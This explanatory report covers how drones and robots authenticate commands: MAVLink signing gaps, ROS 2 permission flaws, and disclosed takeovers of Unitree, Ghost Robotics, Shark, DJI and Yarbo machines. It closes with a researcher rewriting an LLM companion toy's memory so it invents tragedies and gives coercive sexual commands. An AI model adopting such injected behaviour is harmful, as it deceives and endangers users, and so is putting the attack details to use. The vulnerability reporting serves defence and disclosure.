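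If the owner loses every copy of the key, PX4 deliberately offers no way to recover the drone by software, because an attacker could use it too. The owner must delete the key from the memory card or reinstall the firmware through a debugging port. ArduPilot instead exempts USB from signing, so anyone with a cable, including the owner, can replace the key. In both systems, signing gives little protection against someone holding the drone.

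If a firm's drones land in strangers' gardens, a thief can take one and read the signing key from its PX4 memory card. If the whole fleet shares that key, the firm has to replace it on every drone, ground station and accessory, and PX4 has no automatic way to do this. The firm also has to replace the key everywhere when an employee who knows it leaves. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage from a theft, but the firm then has more keys to keep track of.

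### Gaps that remain with signing on

PX4 accepts a few kinds of message without a signature, because some equipment that sends them can't sign. One is the heartbeat, a regular signal that a device is present and working. Another reports the condition of the radio link. Neither tells the drone where to fly, but a forged heartbeat could make a disconnected device appear to be still in contact.

Until recently, the exceptions also included warnings about nearby aircraft. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* as it stood in May 2026, a drone accepted unsigned traffic warnings over any link, so an outsider could report an aircraft that didn't exist. A drone that automatically avoids other aircraft may change course in response, so a false warning can work almost like a command. Since version 1.18, a drone accepts unsigned warnings only through a connection that its owner has set aside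 for a traffic receiver.

ArduPilot has a broader exception. Signing protects only links that run version 2 of MAVLink, so a port set to version 1 stays open.

Protection against replay depends on the drone's clock. MAVLink's specification recommends saving the time at least once a minute and, at start-up, using the later of the saved time and the system clock. PX4 saves the time only when the owner sets a key and when the drone shuts down properly. But most people turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved time is usually from the day the owner set the key. A drone without a battery-backed clock may therefore start up with its time months behind, and it could accept old recorded commands as new until the time is corrected. A maker can prevent this by saving the time more often or fitting a battery-backed clock.

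Signing also leaves the messages readable to eavesdroppers.

Finally, the software that checks the signatures may have mistakes. According to the PX4 project, the signing protocol went through a security audit when it was drafted, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation. Du, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Vulnerabilities in MAVLink Protocol for UAV Hijacking*, found flaws of this kind in the ArduPilot family. One was in how Mission Planner, a popular ground station program, updated the secret key, and another was in how a simulated ArduPilot drone checked times. In a controlled test, the researchers used such weaknesses to inject malicious messages.

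PX4 1.18 also fixed many bugs in the code that reads data from outside devices and links, including one in MAVLink's file-transfer feature. A drone may have to process part of a message before it can check the signature, so bugs in that code can matter even when the cryptography is sound.

### Encrypted radios and private networks

PX4 recommends signing mainly for links with no other protection, and considers it optional if the radio or network already encrypts and authenticates everything. Protecting the whole link hides the messages as well as authenticating them, and it can use standard cryptography that many experts have reviewed.

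That protection varies in quality. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* reports that the firmware in many telemetry radios supports 128-bit AES, a strong and widely used cipher, but uses one unchanging key for every radio in a network. This is the same weakness as a signing key shared by a whole fleet. Army radios are much better protected, but Rebolo and colleagues point out that these radios can't stop a captured ground station from sending orders, because the station is a legitimate user.

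A 5G mobile network encrypts commands only between the drone and the base station. Beyond the base station, they travel in readable form unless the operator adds further protection. Sonaglio and colleagues simulated a 5G network in which an attacker controlled a base station. The attacker rewrote navigation commands as they passed through, and the simulated drone followed the altered commands while the network still showed a healthy connection. MAVLink's ordinary checksum did not prevent this, because it is designed to detect accidental errors and anyone can recalculate it.

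Signing closes this gap because the base station doesn't have the key. The experiment used no real aircraft or radio signals, and an attacker would first have to take control of a base station, which is difficult. Still, the experiment shows that encrypting the radio link doesn't replace a check that runs all the way from the ground station to the drone.

A virtual private network (VPN) can provide such a check by sending all traffic between the two ends through an encrypted, authenticated tunnel. But as CISA notes, a VPN is only as secure as the devices connected to it. If the tunnel ends at the drone's onboard computer, an outsider who takes over that computer can send orders from inside the tunnel. Signing wouldn't stop those orders if the computer also holds the MAVLink key.

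Private networks may also fail to isolate the devices on them from each other. Sonaglio and colleagues tested commercial Nokia equipment for private 5G networks and found that, in its default configuration, three test devices could all reach one another. They then had one device send disruptive traffic. The drone missed 12 of 210 commands in one test and 34 of 209 in another, where the traffic was bounced off a second machine. Signing commands doesn't prevent this kind of disruption or jamming.

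### Post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the public-key signatures in common use, including those in the design by Rebolo and colleagues. MAVLink's scheme relies on a shared key and SHA-256, which a quantum computer would weaken far less. The main reason to change it now is official policy. According to *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), which presents signing hardware for aircraft and spacecraft, the US National Security Agency requires a post-quantum signature called ML-DSA-87 for national security systems and expects new purchases to comply from January 2027. This requirement could affect military drones, but it doesn't bind commercial delivery firms.

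In a 2026 post on ArduPilot's forum, *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a developer proposed adding ML-DSA-87 signatures to MAVLink. The developer had first tried attaching the signature to the end of each message. This failed because many drones receive commands through a relay program, which rebuilds each message and drops whatever follows it. In one test, a 4,668-byte message went into the relay and only 41 bytes came out, so the drone received a valid command with no sign of a signature. The proposal therefore splits the signature into pieces and sends them as ordinary MAVLink messages, which relays pass on.

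The developer reported that, on a server-class processor, signing a command took 509 microseconds, setting up a shared key for the flight took 241, and calculating a short authentication code for a status message took 1.1. *WEPWAWET-CORE* reports 890 microseconds for a smaller version of the same signature on a small embedded processor.

Other developers objected mainly to the signature's size. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, while MAVLink's current one is 6, and one developer called adding it to every message "untenable" for most uses. The proposer replied that only critical commands would carry it, while a shared key would authenticate everything else with 40 extra bytes per message. The critic called this plan a half measure, then conceded that the description might be too dismissive and suggested protecting the whole connection instead. Another developer argued that owners can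 install shared keys over USB before the flight, so the signature should stay about as short as it is now.

The signature's size is a bigger problem than the time it takes to calculate. Sending its 4,627 bytes over a telemetry radio takes about 0.15 seconds at 250 kilobits per second, and 1.9 seconds at 19.2. That is hundreds or thousands of times longer than the 509 microseconds needed to calculate it, which the proposer worried might be too slow for an emergency stop. A faster processor would therefore hardly help.

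In return, the long signature would show which operator gave an order, which MAVLink's shared key can't do. After a bad delivery, the firm could use the signature to prove who had sent the drone there, but the proposer expects that most users won't need such proof for routine flights. Du and colleagues also proposed public-key signatures for MAVLink.

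## How does a robot's internal software decide which program may move it?

Signing protects an order on its way to a robot. Programs inside the robot then turn the order into messages that they send one another, and a program that can join this exchange may be able to move the robot without any signed order. The most popular software for these exchanges is the Robot Operating System (ROS), which runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems*, cite a 2019 forecast that nearly 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 would contain at least one ROS package.

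### Topics and velocity commands

Suppose the pharmacy has a small wheeled robot that carries parcels from the stockroom to the drone. Under ROS, it runs many separate programs, called nodes. One handles the camera, another navigates and a third controls the wheels. The nodes exchange messages through named topics, as in PX4's middleware.

The velocity command is a standard example, which ROS 2's *Understanding topics* also uses. It contains six numbers, which give the robot's speed along each of three axes and its rate of turn around each. The navigation program publishes these commands on the velocity topic, and the wheel controller reads them there and turns the wheels to match. Many robots need a steady stream of such commands to keep moving.

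Any number of programs can publish on a topic, and the listeners work without identifying the sender. This lets a developer replace the navigation program without changing the wheel controller. But if the camera program also publishes velocity commands, the wheel controller receives them alongside the navigation program's and can't distinguish between them. Deciding which program may move the robot therefore means deciding which may publish on the velocity topic.

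### The open first version

In the first version of ROS, any program that could reach the robot's network could listen to any topic, publish on it, or shut down other programs. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (Kim, Smereka and colleagues, 2018) explains that ROS's designers were writing for academics and hobbyists who wanted to share and reuse software, so security was not a focus. Developers later wrote security extensions, but *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) noted that the official releases of ROS still did not include them.

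An open network is tolerable in a laboratory that outsiders cannot reach, but in 2018 DeMarinis and colleagues scanned the internet for ROS and found exposed robots.

Two years later the security company Alias Robotics reported a similar exposure in warehouse robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). According to GCVE (2020), a public database of software flaws, these robots made ROS available on all their network connections. An outsider could get full access through a wired port or, by exploiting a second flaw, over wireless. Because MiR had built the robots' operations around ROS, anyone with that access could control the whole robot.

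Alias Robotics gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10, and the US government's vulnerability database gave it 9.8. According to the entry, the exposure comes from a bad set-up and can be mitigated with proper configuration or custom patches. It lists software up to version 2.8.1.1 as affected, including on robot models from other companies such as UVD Robots, and mentions no actual attack.

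### ROS 2 and its message layer

Open Robotics, the non-profit organisation that maintains ROS, proposed a redesign in 2014. The US Army was among those who wanted better security, since ROS met many of its other needs. The first version required every robot to stay connected to one master program, whose failure could stop them all. The new version, ROS 2, carries messages with the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard that railways, air-traffic control and spacecraft also use. DDS lets programs find each other without a master, by announcing themselves on the network.

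DDS originally had no authentication, encryption or access control either, because its designers assumed a secure network. Its standards body later added a security specification, which is optional in ROS 2.

Without it, owners can still give each group of robots a number, called a domain ID, so that robots from different groups in the same building ignore each other's messages. This prevents mix-ups, but the domain ID is not secret, and a program can join another group by using that group's number.

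### How a program gets permission

The optional protection is called SROS2. According to ROS 2's security manual, the owner first creates a certificate authority, which is a pair of keys for signing other files. Every program gets the authority's public certificate, so it can check anything the owner has signed.

The owner then gives each program an identity, consisting of a private key and a certificate that ties the matching public key to a name. The authority signs the certificate. A stranger can make up a key and a name but can't produce the authority's signature.

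A governance file sets policy for the whole network, such as whether programs must encrypt their messages. A permissions file lists which topics a program may publish to and which it may listen to. The owner signs both files, so an intruder who edits the permissions on the robot invalidates the signature and can't replace it if the signing key is stored elsewhere.

When two programs first connect, they authenticate each other in three messages. They exchange certificates, random numbers and values from which both can calculate the same secret. Each program signs the random numbers with its private key, which proves that it holds the key for its certificate and that the messages are not replayed from an earlier exchange. Each program also checks the other's signed permissions. From then on, they encrypt their messages with keys derived from the shared secret and add a code that reveals any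 alteration.

White and Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 Access Control Policies*, designed the rules to forbid everything that the owner has not explicitly allowed. If one rule allows something and another denies it, the denial wins. In words, the rules for the pharmacy's robot might be:

- The navigation program may listen to the position topic and publish on the velocity topic.
- The camera program may publish on the image topic.
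- The wheel controller may listen to the velocity topic.
- No program may do anything else.

If an attacker takes over the camera program and tries to publish a velocity command, the wheel controller checks the camera program's signed file, finds no permission to publish velocity commands, and ignores the command.

This works only if the two programs have separate permissions. In ROS 2, several programs can share one set of security files, called an enclave. In the simplest arrangement in ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, all programs share a single enclave. The camera program then has the same permission to move the robot as the navigation program, much as any device with a drone's MAVLink key can sign messages for the others.

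The permissions also don't cover what a command contains. If the navigation program is a learned controller and someone misleads it, its commands still come from an approved program. Stopping them would take a further check, such as a gate between the controller and the motors.

### Flaws in the message layer

Signed permissions help only if the software underneath them is secure. In 2021 Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues from Trend Micro, Alias Robotics and other companies tested the six most common DDS products by analysing their network messages and sending the products malformed data. Their paper, *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, reports 13 vulnerabilities, with possible effects ranging from blocked service to loss of control.

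Ubuntu's *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)* separates flaws in how the software handles network messages from flaws in how it handles configuration files. The most widespread message-handling flaw let an attacker use DDS devices to flood another computer with traffic, which could block a robot but not take it over. A malicious configuration file could crash the software or give an attacker initial access.

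Maggi and colleagues also scanned the internet for a month and found more than 600 DDS services in 34 countries, belonging to about 100 organisations, although DDS is not supposed to be reachable from the public internet. Not all of these services ran on robots, since DDS has many other uses.

Alias Robotics publicised the flaws as a threat to ROS 2 with potentially "devastating consequences". Open Robotics replied to Robotics 24/7, a trade publication, that most or all of the issues had been addressed and that nobody had documented a real attack. It went through the 13 by product:

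| DDS product | Flaws | Open Robotics' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone DDS | 2 | Patched |
| Fast DDS | 1 | A flooding attack, for which guidance exists |
| OpenDDS | 3 | ROS 2 does not support this product |
| GurumDDS | 3 | Not in wide use |
| RTI Connext DDS | 4 | Proprietary, so the ROS community can't fix it directly |

Katherine Scott of Open Robotics added that the flaws were in particular companies' products, not in ROS itself or the DDS specification. The list supports her claim about ROS, but her claim about the specification is harder to reconcile with Ubuntu's account that the flooding flaw affected every product because it came from the standard.

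Víctor Mayoral Vilches, co-founder of Alias Robotics and a co-author of the DDS study, answered that several flaws remained open and that some of the proposed fixes did not work. His company sells security software for robots, so it benefits when people worry about robot security, but he said he had filed public reports that others could check. Maggi and colleagues write that the vendors patched or mitigated the vulnerabilities. A DDS vendor's patch still has to be installed on each robot, and a robot maker may not know which DDS version its product contains.

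### Flaws in the security tools

Two later studies examined robots with SROS2 switched on. Both assumed the attacker already controlled something inside the system, so neither shows that an outsider could break in.

Deng and colleagues considered a team of robots in which one was hostile. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, so they extracted the parts that handle communication and described them in a formal language. A program called a model checker then searched this description for sequences of events that broke a security requirement.

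The researchers found four vulnerabilities that let the hostile robot send messages to programs it had no right to reach, read topics closed to it, and learn about the system's security settings. They confirmed the flaws in simulation and on physical robots, using software from Open Robotics and Amazon. One hostile robot could shut down the whole system or mislead other robots into crashing.

Open Robotics acknowledged the flaws and added a mitigation to SROS2. Deng and colleagues called this mitigation temporary and proposed a deeper fix, in which the sender encrypts each message so that only approved recipients can read it. They published the fix as a separate library that doesn't require changes to ROS 2.

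In 2025, Xia and colleagues studied a more everyday risk, a hostile program on an otherwise uncompromised robot. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they checked, 45 used packages from outside developers, often for important functions such as planning. A pharmacy could therefore install an attacker's code itself, as part of a useful package.

Researchers found five weaknesses. The most serious was that SROS2 ties permissions to a program's name rather than to the program itself. A hostile program could start a second one that escaped the restrictions on the first and, if it had obtained another program's security files, use that program's permissions. The researchers tested this in a simulated office where only a delivery robot had permission to open two private rooms. A cleaning robot they controlled got a door to open, and a similar test succeeded with SROS2 turned on.

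A second test used Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, in which several programs share one topic for the vehicle's position. SROS2 checks whether a program may publish on a topic, but the programs receiving a message can't tell which approved program sent it. A hostile program with access to the topic published false positions, and the car's estimate of its location drifted from its true position. The effect resembles satellite spoofing, except that the false data came from inside the car.

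Connecting old and new systems creates another security gap. Many projects still contain parts written for the first version of ROS, and a program called a bridge passes messages between those parts and ROS 2. Because the old side has no security, a program that SROS2 had barred from a topic could send its message through the bridge instead. In the researchers' test, this let a hostile robot flip another robot's camera image upside down and copy its pictures.

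Leaked security files are also hard to cancel. The owner must either wait for them to expire or replace the files on every device and restart the programs. The sample permissions file in ROS 2's *Setting access controls* is valid for ten years. Deng and colleagues found that robots could regain permissions even with expired files.

The ROS 2 team acknowledged the weaknesses and discussed them at a committee meeting, but Xia and colleagues don't report a fix. They suggest tying each enclave to one program, authenticating individual messages and inspecting outside packages before installing them. To help with inspection, they built a tool that lists the topics a package uses, so developers can spot unexpected overlaps. It found 92.6% of 539 known topics.

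### A robot dog without the check

The Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, used DDS without its security features. *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, published in the US government's National Vulnerability Database in February 2026, says that several versions of the robot's firmware had no authentication or authorisation on a DDS topic that accepts new programs. An attacker on the same local network could therefore plant their own code. The code would run only after a user took a particular action on the robot's controller, but it would then have full control of the robot's computer and survive a restart.

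Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng discovered the flaw, which scores 8.5 out of 10 for severity. A working demonstration exists. The entry in GCVE (2026), updated in May, lists the affected versions but no fix. Unitree's robots have had separate flaws in their wireless connections.

This attack required much less than the attacks on SROS2. The attacker did not have to control a program on the robot or obtain anyone's security files, because the topic did not require any. Properly configured SROS2 would block this attacker, though the robot would still have the weaknesses that Xia and colleagues describe.

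### Why owners leave security off

ROS 2 comes with security off, and a robot ignores its security files until the owner turns security on. Even then, a program whose security files are missing or faulty still starts without protection unless the owner chooses a strict mode. Like PX4's open default, these settings leave the maker responsible for securing the finished robot.

One reason to leave security off is that it slows communication. In 2018, Kim and colleagues measured this effect by sending messages between two computers, first over a cable and then over Wi-Fi. In some of the wired tests, SROS2 almost doubled the delay. It also nearly halved the amount of data the connection could carry. A virtual private network reduced performance much less, particularly over Wi-Fi, but it protects only the connection between machines and can't give the camera program fewer rights than the navigation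 program.

These figures come from an early version of ROS 2 running in virtual machines, so they are a poor guide to a robot built today. The more useful finding is that the delay from encryption grew with message size. The six numbers in a velocity command take up only 48 bytes, whereas an uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 921,600. Protecting the commands that move a robot should therefore add little delay, and most of the delay should come from protecting data from its cameras and other sensors.

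Managing certificates may put off more owners than the delay does. Each enclave needs three files of its own, plus three that all the enclaves share. A robot with 30 separately restricted programs needs 93 files, which somebody has to create, sign, distribute and eventually renew. Ubuntu's *Robotics security* points out that this involves technology the average roboticist may not know. SROS2 includes tools that generate the files and can encrypt all traffic by default, but the owner still has to decide what each program may do.

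Strict permissions also slow ordinary development. Engineers often rename topics when they fit existing programs into a new robot. In strict mode, a program won't start if its new topic is missing from its signed permissions, so engineers must edit and sign a file again after every such change. An engineer tired of doing this may be tempted to allow whole groups of topics with one broad pattern. White and Fazzari discourage this because a pattern can grant more than its author intended.

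Outsiders can't easily tell how many deployed robots have security turned on. Internet scans find only robots that are exposed to the internet, which are unlikely to be typical. They would miss a well-protected robot on a private warehouse network. A useful count would require makers to disclose their settings or testers to examine a representative sample of finished products.

### Zenoh

ROS 2 no longer depends entirely on DDS. Zenoh, a newer message layer, received the highest level of support in the Kilted release, according to *Wire Breaking Change in rmw_zenoh for ROS 2 Jazzy*, a forum post by its developers. *Lyrical Luth*, the documentation for the May 2026 release of ROS 2, lists Zenoh at the same support level as the leading DDS products, but Fast DDS remains the default. That release will have support until May 2031, so DDS will remain common for years.

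Zenoh is a separate protocol, so a robot that uses it in place of DDS avoids the flaws in particular DDS products. But the signed permissions and encryption described above rely on DDS security plug-ins, so a maker that switches has to set up and test Zenoh's own protections. The change probably won't help with weaknesses above the message layer, such as an outside package that abuses its permission to publish on a shared topic.

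## How have walking robots, robot arms and home robots been taken over?

Ground robots take orders over many of the same channels as drones. Most of their publicly known takeovers began at the Bluetooth link used to set up a new robot's Wi-Fi, the link to the operator's controller, or the maker's cloud service.

### One key for every robot

A new robot usually has no keyboard, so many robots get the name and password of the local Wi-Fi network from a phone over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. Suppose the pharmacy unpacks a robot dog to carry parcels across its yard. The robot has never connected to the pharmacist's phone, so without further proof it can't tell that phone from a passer-by's.

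On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on this setup step in robots from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The attack worked on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to the official record, NVD (2025), one flaw could affect such different machines because they share firmware.

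Unitree encrypted the setup messages, but it built the same key into every robot, and Makris had published that key in July. The robot also checked that the sender was authenticated, but anyone who could encrypt a fixed word with the shared key passed.

The other fault was that Unitree's software used the Wi-Fi network name and password without checking them, when it should have treated them only as text. A stranger could disguise instructions as Wi-Fi details, and the robot would run them as root, the account with full control of a computer.

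If each robot had had its own key, an attacker would have needed the key for the specific robot they were targeting. Strict input checks would have stopped even someone with the right key from running code through the Wi-Fi settings.

The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but they had gained full access to it. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also install software that copied data and blocked new firmware without the owner noticing.

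Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September Unitree posted a statement saying it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. In the passage IEEE Spectrum quotes, the company names neither the flaw nor a firmware version, so an owner could not have used it to check a particular robot.

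Makris was also worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2. He said the researchers had tried to warn them before publication but got no answer. Víctor Mayoral Vilches of Alias Robotics, who was not involved in UniPwn, advised owners to keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. He said owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

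### A cloud service that gave out keys

Eleven months later, Olivier Laflamme, who had helped find the flaw in the Go2's internal messaging, published UniBLEed. It concerns Unitree's G1 EDU, a separate model from the standard G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two independent ways to get full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, one from a nearby network and one over Bluetooth.

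The Bluetooth setup was better protected than the one in UniPwn. The robot still accepted the opening messages from any device in range, but it rejected Wi-Fi details from a sender without the right key. However, an outsider could get another robot's key from Unitree's cloud service, which checked that the person asking had a valid Unitree account but not that the robot belonged to that account.

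With the key, Laflamme could reach the code that handles Wi-Fi details. That code had a buffer overflow, meaning it accepted more data than it had set aside space for, and the excess could change what the program did. As before, input from the setup link led to full control, but through a different mistake.

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published on 27 August. Laflamme says the check blocks the attack in the exact form he demonstrated. Someone whose account was linked to the robot, or who already had its key, could still attack it. A server change can't revoke a key obtained earlier, so the robot's own software also needed a fix.

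In August, The Hacker News found no Unitree guidance naming a repaired firmware version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it. He praised the company's security team for its quick response and received $6,700 in rewards for his reports. This is a marked improvement on the silence that Makris and Finisterre described a year earlier. Nobody has confirmed whether the two flaws affect other Unitree models.

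### How far could an attack spread?

The researchers behind UniPwn called their attack "wormable", meaning that it could copy itself from one machine to the next without help from a person. A hijacked Unitree robot has its own Bluetooth radio, so in principle it could find other Unitree robots in range and take them over in the same way, and those robots could then do the same. Laflamme also called UniBLEed wormable.

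There is little evidence that a worm could spread this way. The published UniPwn demonstration only restarted a robot, which doesn't show that the attack can pass to another one. Laflamme tested the spread, but only between two G1 robots in one room. A Chinese team also took over a Unitree robot by voice and showed it passing the attack to a second robot nearby. These tests make it believable that an attack can pass from one robot to the next, but a worm would have to repeat that many times.

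A worm spreads to a growing number of robots if each hijacked robot infects more than one new robot on average, and dies out if the average is below one. At an average of two, ten hijacked robots infect twenty more, which infect forty. At an average of half, ten infect five, which infect two or three, and the outbreak ends. A robot dog in a private house may never come near another one, but a university laboratory, a trade fair or a warehouse could hold dozens. An outbreak might therefore spread within one building and go no further, unless somebody carried a hijacked robot elsewhere.

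As Laflamme demonstrated it, UniBLEed needed a fresh key from Unitree's cloud service for every new robot, so Unitree could stop the spread with one change on its servers. UniPwn needed nothing from Unitree, because every robot already held the same key. In theory, UniPwn could therefore spread more easily from robot to robot, but its developers published no test of this.

### A stranger on the controls of a robot dog

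Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog from Ghost Robotics that its operator steers from a tablet. Here the weak point was the operator's session, the period in which a robot accepts commands from one connected controller.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, made the first official record in October 2025, when it registered a flaw rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. According to OffSeq's reproduction of the record, *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), the robot and its tablet communicated without encryption or authentication, using a protocol based on MAVLink. An outsider could record genuine traffic, imitate the tablet, and send any valid command from another computer. The robot accepted remote connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network.

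Like MAVLink drones, Ghost Robotics' walking robot accepts unsigned commands by default. Message signing would block such commands if the company's version of the protocol still supports it.

On 27 July 2026 INCIBE published three more flaws, which Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio had found in version 5.5.0 of the controller app. Suppose a guard is using a Vision 60 to patrol a depot at night. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an outsider who has joined the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could do the following:

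- open the robot's administration page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop
- connect with a modified app during the guard's session, watch the video and partly control the robot without the guard noticing
- get between the tablet and the robot, disconnect the guard and keep the guard from regaining control

The lock-out is the most serious of these, because a guard who has lost the session loses the usual way to steer back or stop a robot that turns the wrong way, and may have to approach it while it is moving. The open emergency stop seems less dangerous on its own, since there are reasons to let a robot accept a stop from almost anyone, but an outsider could still use it to halt a patrol at any time.

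All three attacks require access to the robot's own Wi-Fi network, so the network's password is the main barrier. The password offers limited protection, because anyone allowed onto the network for another purpose also has that access.

INCIBE listed no solution in July and recorded no exploitation of the flaws. On 4 December, Modern Robotics & A.I. still found no solution in the agency's advisory. The record from 2025 refers to different software, version 0.27.2, so readers can't tell from the version numbers whether Ghost Robotics repaired the earlier flaw. But one of the 2026 flaws is again a lack of cryptographic protection for messages between operator and robot, which suggests the company had not added such protection throughout the system.

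### Robot arms without a cage

Most industrial robot arms work inside a cage that keeps people out of reach. Arms from Universal Robots work next to people without a cage, so they rely partly on software limits to keep people safe. In 2017 the security company IOActive remotely hacked the software that controls these arms and disabled key safety features, according to Fortune (2017). IOActive warned that an attacker could then program an arm to injure the people around it.

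The researchers' main point is that if the software that moves an arm can also switch off the limits on its movement, an outsider who takes over that software controls both. The limits therefore protect against a takeover only if the hijacked software can't change them. The researchers did not need to make an arm hit anyone to support this.

IOActive's report also covered SoftBank's humanoids Pepper and NAO and two small robots from the Chinese maker UBTech. It warned that outsiders could use such robots to spy on their owners, harm them or damage property. Owners of talking humanoids and factory managers thus faced much the same problem in 2017, years before either kind of robot used language models.

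### Orders from the maker's cloud

Many home robots receive orders from their owner's phone only through the maker's cloud service. When the owner presses "clean the kitchen", the app sends the order to the service, which passes it to the robot over a connection that the robot keeps open. This lets people start a vacuum from the office, but the service must check, for every order, whether the sender is allowed to command that robot.

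Each Shark vacuum uses a certificate to log in to a service run on Amazon's computers. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the arrangement to giving every vacuum a private inbox for its orders. A researcher who goes by tokay0 took a Shark vacuum apart and copied its certificate. Shark's rules let anyone with one vacuum's certificate write to the inboxes of other vacuums in the same region, which is one of the separate locations where Amazon groups its data centres.

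The certificate was genuine, so better authentication would not have helped. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes the security tester Edwin Shuttleworth calling the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reports that commands sent with the certificate ran with full control of the vacuum's computer.

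The researcher tested the attack on two vacuums he had bought, using the first to take control of the second. On models with the right hardware, he could access the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

The researcher watched one Amazon region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these devices, 673,816 (about 44%) sent a reply associated with the feature he had used. According to Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), he observed their traffic without trying to take them over, so 673,816 is a rough count of devices that might have accepted his commands. The count also doesn't show how many held a certificate with the excessive permissions, which he called "even more difficult" to find out.

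CyberInsider (2026) reports that SharkNinja, the maker, acknowledged the researcher's report in March 2026 but still had not repaired the flaw four months later, when he published it on 13 July. SharkNinja repaired it a week later, on 20 July, and told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem. The researcher also lists the flaw as patched. Owners did not have to do anything, because the faulty rules were on the maker's side.

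The drone maker DJI had a similar problem with its Romo robot vacuum in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers, and found that they gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). He could have watched and listened through their cameras and microphones, but he reported the flaw instead. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports that DJI sent out automatic patches.

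### Mowers

A hijacked robot mower is more dangerous than a hijacked vacuum because it has blades. In May 2026 Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, disclosed that he could remotely take over thousands of Yarbo garden robots. To prove it, he had his own mower run over him, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), which mentions no injury. An attacker could also re-arm a mower after somebody had pressed its emergency stop.

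Yarbo's system had several of the faults found separately in other robots. Every mower had the same root password. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026), a mower accepted control messages from any device on its local network without authentication. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) describes hidden remote access that owners could not switch off and that remained after a factory reset.

The cloud service had two faults that needed separate repairs. According to CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026), the phone app contained the same login details for the service for every user and robot. The service also did not limit which robots a logged-in user could command. Even with the shared login removed, an attacker with one stolen account could still have commanded the whole fleet.

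Yarbo confirmed Makris's main findings, apologised and credited him. It temporarily shut down its remote diagnostic connections, reset the root passwords and promised separate credentials for each robot. In its advisory, CISA told owners to update the app to version 3.17.4 and said that a server update would enforce the missing limits automatically. The agency knew of no attacks that used the flaws.

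Yarbo also decided to keep its staff's remote access to customers' mowers, with tighter controls and a record of each use. Malwarebytes objects that owners can't remove this access or opt out. Remote diagnosis can help owners whose mowers break down, but even owners who never ask for help bear the risk that someone else gets in the same way.

Mammotion, a competitor of the mower maker Yarbo, has had similar problems. In September researchers reported 14 flaws in its services, some of which let an outsider control a mower remotely. The researchers could have retrieved about 337,000 accounts, according to Olivier (2026) in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*.

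### A toy that changed its story

In October 2026, it became public that Azdoufal had found another open fleet, of talking toys called Eiliko. Energize Lab makes these small companion robots, which hold conversations using a large language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) recounts an investigation by The Verge, which found that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

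A reporter tested this by buying an Eiliko and talking to it for ten minutes. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript, including the toy's answer, "Your secrets are safe with me," when the reporter asked whether it shared what it heard.

After watching the toy robot's conversations by reading transcripts, Azdoufal changed its stored memory and the way its language model responded. The toy began calling the reporter Martha, made up a fatal car crash involving the reporter's parents and argued that the Earth is flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (Boero, 2026) describes this as remotely hijacking the robot's personality.

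This was a takeover even though the robot's motors did nothing unusual, because an outsider decided how it behaved towards the person in front of it. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, such as when it warned the reporter against getting into a stranger's car. But those safeguards depend on how the model answers particular questions, and they did nothing to keep Azdoufal out of its settings.

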